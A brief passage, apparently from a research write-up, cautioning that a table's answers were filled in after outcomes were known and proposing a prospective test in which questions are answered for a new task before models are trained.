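Finally, the answers were entered in the table after the outcomes were known, so a good fit is weak evidence that the questions can predict outcomes. A better test would be to answer the questions for a new task, predict whether the easier solution will help or hinder, and then train the models.
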